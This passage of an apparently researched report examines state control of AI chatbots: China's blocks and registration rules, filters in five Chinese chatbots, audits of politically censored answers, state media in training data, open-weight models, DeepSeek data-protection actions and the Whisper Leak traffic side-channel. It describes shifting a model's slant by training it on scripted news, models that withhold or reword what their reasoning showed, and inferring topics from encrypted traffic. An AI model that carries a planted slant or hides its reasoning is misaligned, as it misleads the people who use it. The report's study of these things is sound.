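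Bao and colleagues conclude that geographical restrictions have been ineffective in science. Their data firmly support a narrower claim, that the restrictions did not keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science. The data can't show how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without restrictions, because OpenAI excluded China from the start and there is no earlier period of open access to compare. Vietnam and Egypt, which gained access in November 2023, would offer a better test if they produced enough preprints, but almost all the papers in the restricted group came from China, Russia and Iran, where access never opened.

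The preprints also predate July 2024, when OpenAI closed its developer interface. The closure may have made access harder for scientists who had gained it easily in 2023.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the substitutes explains much of the difference in how far blocking changed what people used. Ukrainians leaving VK could join Facebook, but Instagram had no close equivalent in China, and Chinese scientists in early 2023 had no domestic chatbot open to everyone. The same restriction should therefore lead more people to switch once a good domestic model exists. Russian users reportedly switched to other models in late 2026.

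People do not always move to an alternative when a source is blocked or removed. *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Golovchenko, Pedersen and Raaschou-Pedersen, 2025) used more than 12 million comments to show that users moved to other pro-Kremlin channels after YouTube removed Russian state channels worldwide in 2022. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) found that after the European Union banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik the same year, pro-Russian posts on Twitter fell by 21.7% among EU users connected to those outlets, and other suppliers did not make up for the loss. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns a company's removal of channels, the second concerns a ban by governments, and the studies measured different things.

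Whether people get around a block also depends on how much they need the service and how often they have to go to the trouble. A scientist who wants help with a few abstracts a year can put up with an hour of trouble each time. Someone who posts on VK ten times a day faces the block every day, and even a few seconds' delay discourages casual posts. Everyday chatbot use, such as asking for a recipe or help with a letter, is more like posting on VK in this respect. A programmer who depends on a model needs it for work, as the scientist does, and uses it as often as the VK user posts, so a paid VPN or relay service is worth the money.

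Checks on payment and identity work differently from a slow connection. A foreign phone number is hard to get but may be needed only once, after which the account works like any other. A subscription needs an accepted bank card every month. Relay services handle both for their customers, who must trust a stranger with whatever they type. None of these studies measures the effect of such checks separately. VK's users already had accounts, and it isn't clear from the scientists' abstracts whether the author paid, borrowed an account or used a relay.

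The people studied are rarely typical. Before Chen and Yang offered anyone a tool to get around blocking, 22.0% of their students at an elite university already used one, compared with 3.4% at a lower-ranked university in the same city. They estimated that about 3% of all Chinese internet users regularly bought such tools.

### When a block fails among researchers and works on everyone else

Two hypothetical countries each have a million internet users, of whom 10,000 are researchers. One blocks a foreign chatbot and the other leaves it open. Among researchers, 11% use the chatbot in the open country and 22% in the blocked one. These are the shares Bao and colleagues found in preprints, applied here to people. Among everyone else in the blocked country, the rate is 3%, based on Chen and Yang's figure and the added assumption that everyone with an evasion tool uses it to reach the chatbot.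 The 20% rate for the general public in the open country is invented.

| | Open country | Blocked country |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers using the chatbot | 11% of 10,000 = 1,100 | 22% of 10,000 = 2,200 |
| Other people using it | 20% of 990,000 = 198,000 | 3% of 990,000 = 29,700 |
| All users | 199,100 | 31,900 |

Across the population, the blocked country has 84% fewer users than the open one. Someone who studied only scientific papers would find twice as much use in the blocked country and conclude that the block had failed. The blocked country has fewer users overall as long as more than about 3.1% of the general public in the open country use the chatbot, so the result doesn't depend much on the invented figure.

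A company or government trying to keep a model away from a rival country's scientists would have achieved nothing with this block, but one trying to keep it from the general public would have mostly succeeded. The 3% is the weakest assumption because it leaves out people who use relay services. If relays raised that share to 15%, the blocked country would have only 24% fewer users than the open one.

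## 2023–2026: domestic models in place of foreign ones

People in China who give up on ChatGPT can use DeepSeek or Doubao without a VPN. Signing up is also easier, because ChatGPT has required a foreign phone number, while some Chinese chatbots accept only mainland ones, as Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues found when choosing services for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*.

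China blocked ChatGPT in early 2023, months before Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public at the end of August. Cao (2026), in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*, reports 602 million users in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year, which implies about 249 million at the end of 2024. ChatGPT was blocked throughout that year, so the block alone can't explain the increase. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Ablove and colleagues, developers paid $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. The block kept out a strong competitor, but large numbers of people seem to have started using chatbots only when domestic ones became good and cheap.

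Official counts need careful reading. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports more than 600 million "registered uses" a year earlier, but that figure probably counts accounts, and one person can have several.

### Registering a model in China

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through a developer interface, but not models that a university or company runs without offering them to the public. Public services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image, among other things. The provider is responsible for the content as its producer, even when a user asked for it. A provider that discovers illegal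 output must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people also need a security assessment and a filing. In practice, a generative AI product needs two filings, one with the Cyberspace Administration of China for its algorithm and one with the agency's provincial branch for the service, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Apps that only call a model already on the register go through a simpler local registration.

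Under Article 20, if a service from outside mainland China doesn't comply with these rules, the internet regulator tells other agencies to take "technical measures" against it. China had already been blocking ChatGPT for months, so the article formalized an existing practice.

China's register of generative AI services held 64 services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. By the end of 2025 it held 748, plus 435 locally registered apps and functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). People in China can therefore choose among many chatbots, but the same regulator oversees all the registered ones.

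A national standard in force since November 2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), specifies what regulators can test. It lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Providers must compile at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update them weekly. They must also write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

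Two further sets of at least 500 questions test refusals. The model should refuse one set and answer the other, which covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't comply by making its model refuse every question about China. The model has to give acceptable answers to some of them, which may be one reason some of the audits described below find evasive answers as well as refusals.

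Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organizations that drafted the standard. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated it, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Still, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a campaign in 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所 (Merits & Tree).

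Registration also affects foreign products. The Chinese regulator registered Apple's on-device AI service in July 2026, more than two years after Apple first presented its AI features. Apple plans to bring these features to Chinese iPhones in December 2026, using Alibaba's Qwen for some of them, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). In other countries, Apple introduced a similar link to ChatGPT in 2024. Chinese iPhone owners who ask Siri for help with a document will be able to send it to Qwen from the same menus that lead to a foreign model elsewhere.

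### How five Chinese chatbots block questions

China's border filter can only allow or block a chatbot as a whole, but the company running a domestic chatbot receives each question in readable form, so it can block some questions and answer others.

Ablove and colleagues, who presented their study at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, looked for such blocks in Baidu Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls. They prepared each question in English, Simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked each service every version five times, for a total of 1,200 questions per service.

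A program typed the questions into each service's web page one character at a time, pausing as a person would. It opened a new chat for each question so that earlier questions couldn't influence the answer. The researchers controlled the browser, which let them decrypt its traffic and compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen. When they asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", its server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed a content security warning.

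The earliest block comes at the input stage, before the service searches the web or the model writes anything. If DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen or Doubao blocked a question at this stage once, it did so all five times the question was asked. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts, and a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the killings. Qwen blocked two of three questions on disputed sovereignty in English, yet usually answered both in full in Chinese.

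A block at the output stage depends on what the model writes. A filter checks the answer as it appears, so a user of DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen may see several sentences before an error message replaces them. Baidu Chat sent whole answers to the browser but sometimes displayed only a word or two. Of the questions blocked at output at least once, only about 8% were blocked in all five attempts.

Some services also stop during or after the web search. Baidu Chat stopped 38 times before sending any search results. Kimi stopped 121 times, and Baidu Chat 69 times, after the results reached the browser but before the answer began. The search results the researchers collected sometimes included Wikipedia, the New York Times and China Digital Times, so a chatbot can find pages that China's filter blocks for its users there.

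The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | Input (89%) |

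Ablove and colleagues measured only the filters around each model, not the refusals and evasions the model learned in training. A company whose model already avoids forbidden subjects needs a filter less, so Doubao's low numbers don't mean it is the freest of the five.

They also tested the services over public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same blocking methods. They report no tests from mainland China, where the services might block more. All five companies had changed their services since January 2025, so the exact counts have probably changed.

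### Comparing political answers

In the 2026 study *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models without going through the chatbots' web pages. They did this in up to about 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered events discussed in social media posts that Chinese censors had removed, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

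BaiChuan refused 60% of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The difference in accuracy was smaller. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That could be censorship or an ordinary hallucination by a weak model.

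Pan and Xu then tested explanations other than regulation. Asking in English reduced refusals, but the gap between Chinese and American models remained much larger than the effect of language. This suggests that the absence of these subjects from Chinese-language training text is not the only cause. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, though it should have stayed large if Chinese models were simply worse or more cautious. These results are consistent with censorship under government rules but do not prove it. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 measures, refused least, but it also came out of a university, which may explain the difference. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025.

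Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found few outright refusals from DeepSeek. More often, the model's visible reasoning contained material that its final answer left out or reworded, especially on questions about the Chinese government or calls to mobilize.

A more recent audit, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), better isolates the role of China by changing only the place named in a request. Chinese models refused the same request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests that could lead to collective action, even peaceful action in support of the government. In Chinese, the models more often changed the subject instead of refusing, so counting only refusals misses some of the restriction.

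A model may also refuse a political request out of general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) therefore tested 19 models on requests involving 50 accurate claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. For ten of the models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower than for harmless political claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied 83% of the time for the China-critical claims and 70% for the harmless ones. The study attributes part of the low compliance of two Chinese labs' models to political censorship.

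There is much less evidence on Russian models, although Russian legislation now has categories for "sovereign" and "national" models. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on models from the Russian bank Sber, reports that the strongest ones rank at or near the top for harmlessness on a Russian-language test and score 4% to 9% below the leaders for honesty and helpfulness. These scores don't measure how GigaChat answers questions about the war in Ukraine, so they can't be compared with the Chinese results.

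### State influence on American models

A user who gets past the filter to an American model may still receive answers shaped by the state. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose that answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

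Waight and colleagues trace the difference to training data. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched news scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or articles from a state-approved study app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or institutions, the share reached as much as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by excluding those sites.

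Researchers tested whether scripted news could change a model by training Llama 2 further on it. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects had a weaker effect. This is good evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, though nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic knows how closely the experiment resembles the training of their models.

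The pattern also appears outside China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, the less free the press was, the more favourably models tended to describe the government in that language relative to English. This is a correlation, and other models judged the answers.

These findings do not make ChatGPT in Chinese equivalent to DeepSeek. Waight and colleagues compared a model's answers in different languages, not ChatGPT with DeepSeek. A more favourable answer can still mention censorship or name a dissident, and GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. However, GPT-4o showed a stronger tilt than the older GPT-3.5, 84.0% against 72.6%, in a version of the language test that used another model as the judge.

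Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, found a related problem in English. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the board, as a user in Australia, gave ten commercial models seven prompts, including requests for critical pamphlets and limericks. The models criticized the authorities in places such as Japan, Chile and the United States much more readily than those in China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and other countries that punish such criticism. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

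The board couldn't determine the cause, but suggested that the training data might be biased or that companies might be weighing legal risks. Claude's refusals may not conflict with its results in *InfoOps Bench*, because a model can accept an established fact about Tiananmen and still decline to attack a named leader. The two tests may also have used different versions of Claude.

### Whether slanted answers change beliefs

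These audits measured what models write but not what users believed afterwards. Pan and Xu cite other research showing that models can persuade people. In one experiment, conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and another study found that biased AI could influence political decisions. These results make an effect on beliefs plausible, but they don't show how large it would be for someone who already reads censored news and uses a registered chatbot mostly for homework and recipes.

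Pan and Xu expect the least informed users to lose the most from censorship. A student who asks about Tiananmen out of curiosity loses the answer, while someone who already knows about it may only be testing the system. They didn't test this, but Chen and Yang's experiment gives it some support, since the Beijing students had underestimated how much they would value foreign news until they tried it. Users may also mistake censorship for a fault. A tourist probably would if DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, as it did when Pan and Xu asked, perhaps because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

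A direct test would randomly assign similar people to different models for several months and compare their beliefs before and after. It would also have to record how often they asked about politics, because a strong slant on questions that hardly anyone asks would change few minds.

### Open-weight models as a way round the network

An open-weight model has to cross the border only once. Many of them are small enough to carry by hand. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 35 gigabytes:

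70 billion parameters × 4 bits = 280 billion bits

280 billion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 35 billion bytes, or 35 gigabytes

Developers often release model parameters at 16 bits each, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Rounding them to 4 bits, called quantization, reduces quality somewhat but shrinks the model to about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a 64-gigabyte memory stick. Downloading this version takes about 47 minutes at 100 megabits per second. If the download site is blocked, one person with a working VPN can fetch the file and pass copies to others.

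One copy of a model can also serve many people who never download it. A server inside the country that produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users could give two 500-token answers a second, or 172,800 a day. That is enough for about 17,000 people asking ten questions a day each, though the real number would be lower because many of them would ask at the same time in the evening. Their questions and answers stay on domestic networks, so they don't pass through equipment at the border.

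A server inside the country is still subject to other controls. Russia's TSPU boxes can block a domestic site as easily as a foreign one. In China, the law is the bigger obstacle. A research group can run an unregistered model for its own work, but the 2023 measures apply as soon as it offers the model to the public. Authorities can also easily punish operators inside the country, as they did with a Chongqing studio that resold ChatGPT.

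Chinese regulators have also set rules for models that run on the user's device. Under the 2025 standard, a provider that puts a model on a phone has to activate it through official channels and check its output against a keyword list. The phone keeps safety logs, which the system must be able to upload or export, and receives new keywords when it goes online. Seven on-phone AI services completed their filings in July 2026, according to the bulletin from 植德律师事务所. These rules apply to companies that supply phones and apps, and do little to stop a programmer from running a downloaded model on a laptop.

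Running a Chinese model locally removes the input and output filters that Ablove and colleagues found, because those are part of the hosted service, but the effects of the model's training remain. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 behaved as if censored in several languages and passed this behaviour on to smaller models trained on its answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* also found that open-weight Chinese models refused more requests about China. The owner of a local copy can retrain it. Waight and colleagues needed only a few thousand articles to move Llama 2 towards the Chinese government's positions, and other text could move a model in another direction.

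### What limits a local copy

The 35 gigabytes have to fit in memory while the model runs, along with extra space for each conversation. That is more than most home computers' graphics cards can hold. A laptop can run an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes about 4 gigabytes at the same precision, but its answers are usually worse. Serving thousands of people requires data-centre chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since 2022. So a government that can't stop the file from crossing a border may still limit how many people can use it by controlling the hardware.

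Someone also has to install the software, keep the server running and protect it from intruders. This is routine work for a university computing department but a serious obstacle for a family that has just lost access to ChatGPT. If a more skilled neighbour runs the model for them, they have to trust that person and rely on their electricity supply.

A downloaded model has no information about later events unless its owner connects it to a search tool or retrains it. Each new version is another large download, so when a country blocks a site such as Hugging Face, the block has more effect over time as the copies inside the country become outdated.

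The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones and much larger than the model in the example. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so running it at a useful speed requires a powerful server. A smaller model may be good enough to translate a letter or explain a school exercise, but a programmer who wants the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google still needs to connect to a service that will accept them as a user.

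## 2025–2026: where AI conversations are stored and who can read them

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, several democracies restricted its chatbot. RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app was for a time the most downloaded on the iPhone, ahead of ChatGPT. The app sent what people typed to servers in China. Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany objected to how the company handled this data, not to the chatbot's political answers.

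### Italy, South Korea and Germany

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek's two companies what personal data they collected, how they collected it and whether they trained models on it, according to Hunton's *Italian Garante Investigates DeepSeek's Data Practices*. The Garante (2025) says the companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

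Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* explains that the order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. According to D'Ottavio in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, the order took effect at once and was "definitive", so it has no expiry date.

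When the same regulator objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI geoblocked Italy. DeepSeek instead denied that the regulator had authority over it, and orders are hard to enforce against a company with no office in the country. The Garante also asked the government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*, but it is unclear whether Italian internet providers ever blocked it. It is also unclear whether the order is still in force. Surfshark listed it as a nationwide ban in February 2026, but the same list included South Korea's restriction, which had ended ten months earlier.

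DeepSeek stopped new downloads from the Apple and Google app stores in South Korea on 15 February 2025 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*, 2025), eight days after the country's Personal Information Protection Commission announced an investigation. Lee's *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (2025) calls the suspension "self-imposed", while Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued corrective recommendations regarding DeepSeek's data processing practices* lists an order from the commission on 17 February. Both could be right if the commission formalized a step DeepSeek had already taken.

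On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent. The data included prompts, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the mishandled information and revise its policies. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the commission also found that the service lacked safeguards for children under 14, and DeepSeek added age checks.

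Downloads resumed on 28 April, after a little more than ten weeks. DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy that promised to follow the country's Personal Information Protection Act. It had accepted only some of the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, though Lee writes that it accepted them without mentioning any exceptions. The commission's reported demands covered consent, legal grounds and deletion, but not storing Korean conversations in South Korea.

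Germany tried to enforce the GDPR against DeepSeek through the app stores. The GDPR lets companies send personal data outside the EU if the EU has recognized the destination's protections as adequate or if the company provides its own safeguards. The EU has not recognized China's protections as adequate, and the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had not shown sufficient safeguards and was breaking Article 46(1). On 6 May 2025 she asked the company to meet the requirements, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from the German stores.

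DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires platforms to review such reports but leaves the decision to them. Regulators usually punish GDPR violations with fines, and blocking an app this way would have been new, according to Heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*.

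The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls this route "shaky" and argues that the GDPR's chapter on transfers abroad doesn't apply. The reasoning is probably that users send the data to China themselves when they type into the app, so no company in Europe has transferred it.

Apple and Google both refused to block the DeepSeek app, so it stayed in their German stores. Even if they had blocked it, Germans could still have used DeepSeek's website. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announced a complaint against the refusals under Article 20 of the same act, with a dispute settlement procedure as a possible next step.

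### Bans on government devices

Most other restrictions on DeepSeek apply only to government work. Surfshark lists Australia, Taiwan, Belgium, Czechia, the Netherlands, Canada and several US states among the places that restricted it on government systems or devices. A civil servant there may have to delete the app from a work phone but can still use it at home.

The US government extended its restrictions to federal civilian agencies in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. The order requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, unless they obtain an exception. It does not apply to private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek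 from their systems* (2026).

In *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, Chen (2026) dates the decision to a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model. But the order is dated 24 July, and the government didn't publish it until 20 October, so the model's release can't have prompted the order.

DHS gives two reasons. The first is that DeepSeek's own service stores users' personal information and prompts on servers in China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain them. The second is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Running a model on an agency's own computers would remove the first risk but not the second. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek. Agencies that have not finished removing DeepSeek are encouraged to monitor their employees' traffic for data leaving the network.

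### What a localization law requires

The GDPR allows data to leave Europe under certain conditions, while data localization laws require it to stay in the country by default. Following a chatbot conversation from the moment someone types it helps show how such a law applies.

**What the company must store.** Russia's rule covers the personal data of Russian citizens, which for a chatbot can be almost everything it collects. DeepSeek says it processes all text entries, chat histories and uploaded files, and information about the user's location, devices and networks, according to a summary by the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection. Once the company links a question about an illness to an account and a phone number, it holds health information about an identifiable person.

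Article 18(5) of Russia's personal data law requires a company to first collect personal data in a database inside Russia (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). The company may then send the data abroad, but must notify Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. A foreign model could in principle answer from a server in another country if the question was first stored in a Russian database.

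China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires some companies to store personal data collected in China within the country, and to pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. These requirements apply to operators of critical infrastructure and to companies that handle more personal data than a threshold set by the internet regulator. A popular chatbot would easily have enough users to exceed that threshold.

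Laws that require companies to store data domestically don't necessarily set how long they must keep it. China's personal information law bars companies from keeping personal information longer than its purpose requires, while the Cybersecurity Law requires them to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record connections and security events, so they needn't contain the conversation itself.

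Russia adopted rules in 2016 requiring registered messaging services to keep the text of messages, originally for up to six months. It is less clear whether an AI chatbot counts as such a service. Retention can also change without a localization law. In May 2025, an American court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to assist the police and state security agencies, and the Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when these agencies collect data for criminal investigations or national security. Companies also need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force. Russia's 2016 rules require messaging services to give stored messages to the security services.

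DHS and the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection both emphasize the powers that Chinese law gives the authorities, but neither the Berlin press release nor Bot Mutiny's account of the order cites a case in which officials obtained a DeepSeek user's conversations. The concern is still reasonable, because such requests could easily remain secret.

Police can enforce a demand for AI conversation logs much more easily when the logs are stored in their own country. If the server is abroad, they have to persuade a foreign company or ask its government for help. If it is in their own country, they can seize it or threaten the local staff with punishment.

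### Protection from one state, exposure to another

The case for localization, like the DeepSeek restrictions, starts from the fear that a foreign government will read what people type. DHS warns that conversations could yield intelligence on American people and government programmes. Local storage can also let users enforce their rights in court. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection complained in part that Germans have no enforceable rights in China over data that DeepSeek holds there.

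The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the companies store it abroad. If OpenAI stored European users' conversations in Frankfurt, a US court could still order the company to hand them over.

Russia's personal data law has a similar gap because it doesn't specify who must own the database. The AI law that the Russian parliament passed in July 2026 requires data centres to belong to Russian legal entities, but only for models that seek "sovereign" or "national" status, as Thotahewage and Tarasenko explain.

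The case against localization is that it exposes people to their own government, which can usually do them more harm than a foreign one. Someone in Moscow who asks a chatbot how to contest a protest fine has little to fear from an American intelligence agency reading the question, but storing it in Russia can put them in danger. Localization can protect a Pentagon contractor asking about a weapons part, because the greater danger there is a foreign reader. Its effect on privacy therefore depends largely on how far the user can trust the local police and courts.

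Localization can also cost people the foreign service. A company may decide that a small market isn't worth the expense of local storage, or may refuse to put its users' data within reach of the police. Russia blocked the professional network LinkedIn in 2016 because it had not moved Russians' data into the country. A localization law can thus turn into a network block, and the users who switch to a domestic service have their logs at home anyway. (Some trade agreements limit localization rules for commercial reasons.)

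OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude Russia, so the storage rule there mostly affects people and firms that reach foreign models by other routes. A Russian company that pastes customer records into ChatGPT may be sending personal data abroad without reporting it, as well as bypassing a Russian database. Thotahewage and Tarasenko advise clients not to upload any personal data to AI systems.

### What an internet provider learns without the text

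Storage laws determine who can get a user's conversations from the AI company. An internet provider has only the name of the service, the times and the volume of data. Over several weeks, this is enough to distinguish someone who opens ChatGPT once a month from someone who uses it every night, or to notice that a ministry employee has started using a foreign model.

The amount of data transferred also hints at the kind of use. A 500-token English answer contains roughly 2,300 characters, or a few kilobytes before formatting and other overhead. A five-megabyte scanned contract is about two thousand times as large, so an observer can guess that the user uploaded a file, though not what was in it.

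The pattern of an encrypted answer can also reveal its topic. McDonald and Bar Or showed this in Whisper Leak by training classifiers on questions about money laundering. They held back 20 of their 100 phrasings for the final test, so the classifier could not succeed by memorizing the traffic from particular questions. They inserted extra spaces into the prompts, which stopped the services from reusing stored answers.

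The size of the pieces usually revealed more than their timing. For Mistral's large model, the best classifier reached a perfect score of 100% from sizes alone but only 64% from timing alone. A random guess would score about 50%. Services also differed widely:

| Service tested | Best score | Average tokens in each piece |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, on DeepSeek's service | 99.4% | 1.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus | 99.1% | 4.4 |
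| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 17.7 |
| Amazon's Nova Lite | 71.2% | 2.2 |

Sending several tokens together hides some of the pattern. Google and Anthropic already did this, probably to reduce the number of messages rather than to protect privacy. It did not help Alibaba much: the company sent more than four tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99%.

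### Why rare topics are hard to find

A high score on a test doesn't mean that a government could pick out the right people. In the test, nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. In real traffic hardly any would be, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce far more wrong names than right ones. McDonald and Bar Or's 10,000-to-one projection allows for this. The share of alarms that are correct is called precision:

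precision = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

For eight of the 28 models, the researchers projected 100% precision even when the classifier caught half of the target conversations. That projection depends on the classifier having raised no false alarms in the test. The published percentages imply that each test included about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected. One false alarm in 2,340 is equivalent to about 4.3 in 10,000. If there is one target conversation among those 10,000 and the classifier catches it half the time, precision is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.3), or about 10%. This matches the projection for OpenAI's o1-mini, so one misclassified conversation in the test could account for the difference between 100% and 10%.

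Suppose an internet provider monitors a million conversations, and its classifier catches 20% of those on a given topic but wrongly flags one in 2,340 of the rest. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, the provider gets 20 correct alarms and about 427 false ones. If one in 100 is, it gets 2,000 correct alarms and about 423 false ones. The method therefore works much better for topics that many people discuss, such as an election, than for a rare crime. It also works better if the provider waits for several flagged conversations from the same subscriber.

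The experiment tested only single questions on one topic, and did not include questions in Russian or Persian about a protest. McDonald and Bar Or think longer conversations would reveal more, and their classifiers improved with more training data. But real networks are noisier than the cloud machines they used.

Related work suggests that some systems reveal more than the topic. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, Schneier's collection of research, describes a test in which an observer tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent to systems that speed up answers by guessing several tokens ahead. The observer was right more than 75% of the time on all four designs tested when answers were fairly predictable. With more varied answers, accuracy fell to 24% on one design, still far above the 2% expected by chance. These figures apply only to prompts on the list, and a real user's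 question would rarely be among them.

### How the companies responded

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, five months before they published. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers, unnamed in the paper, declined to act or never replied.

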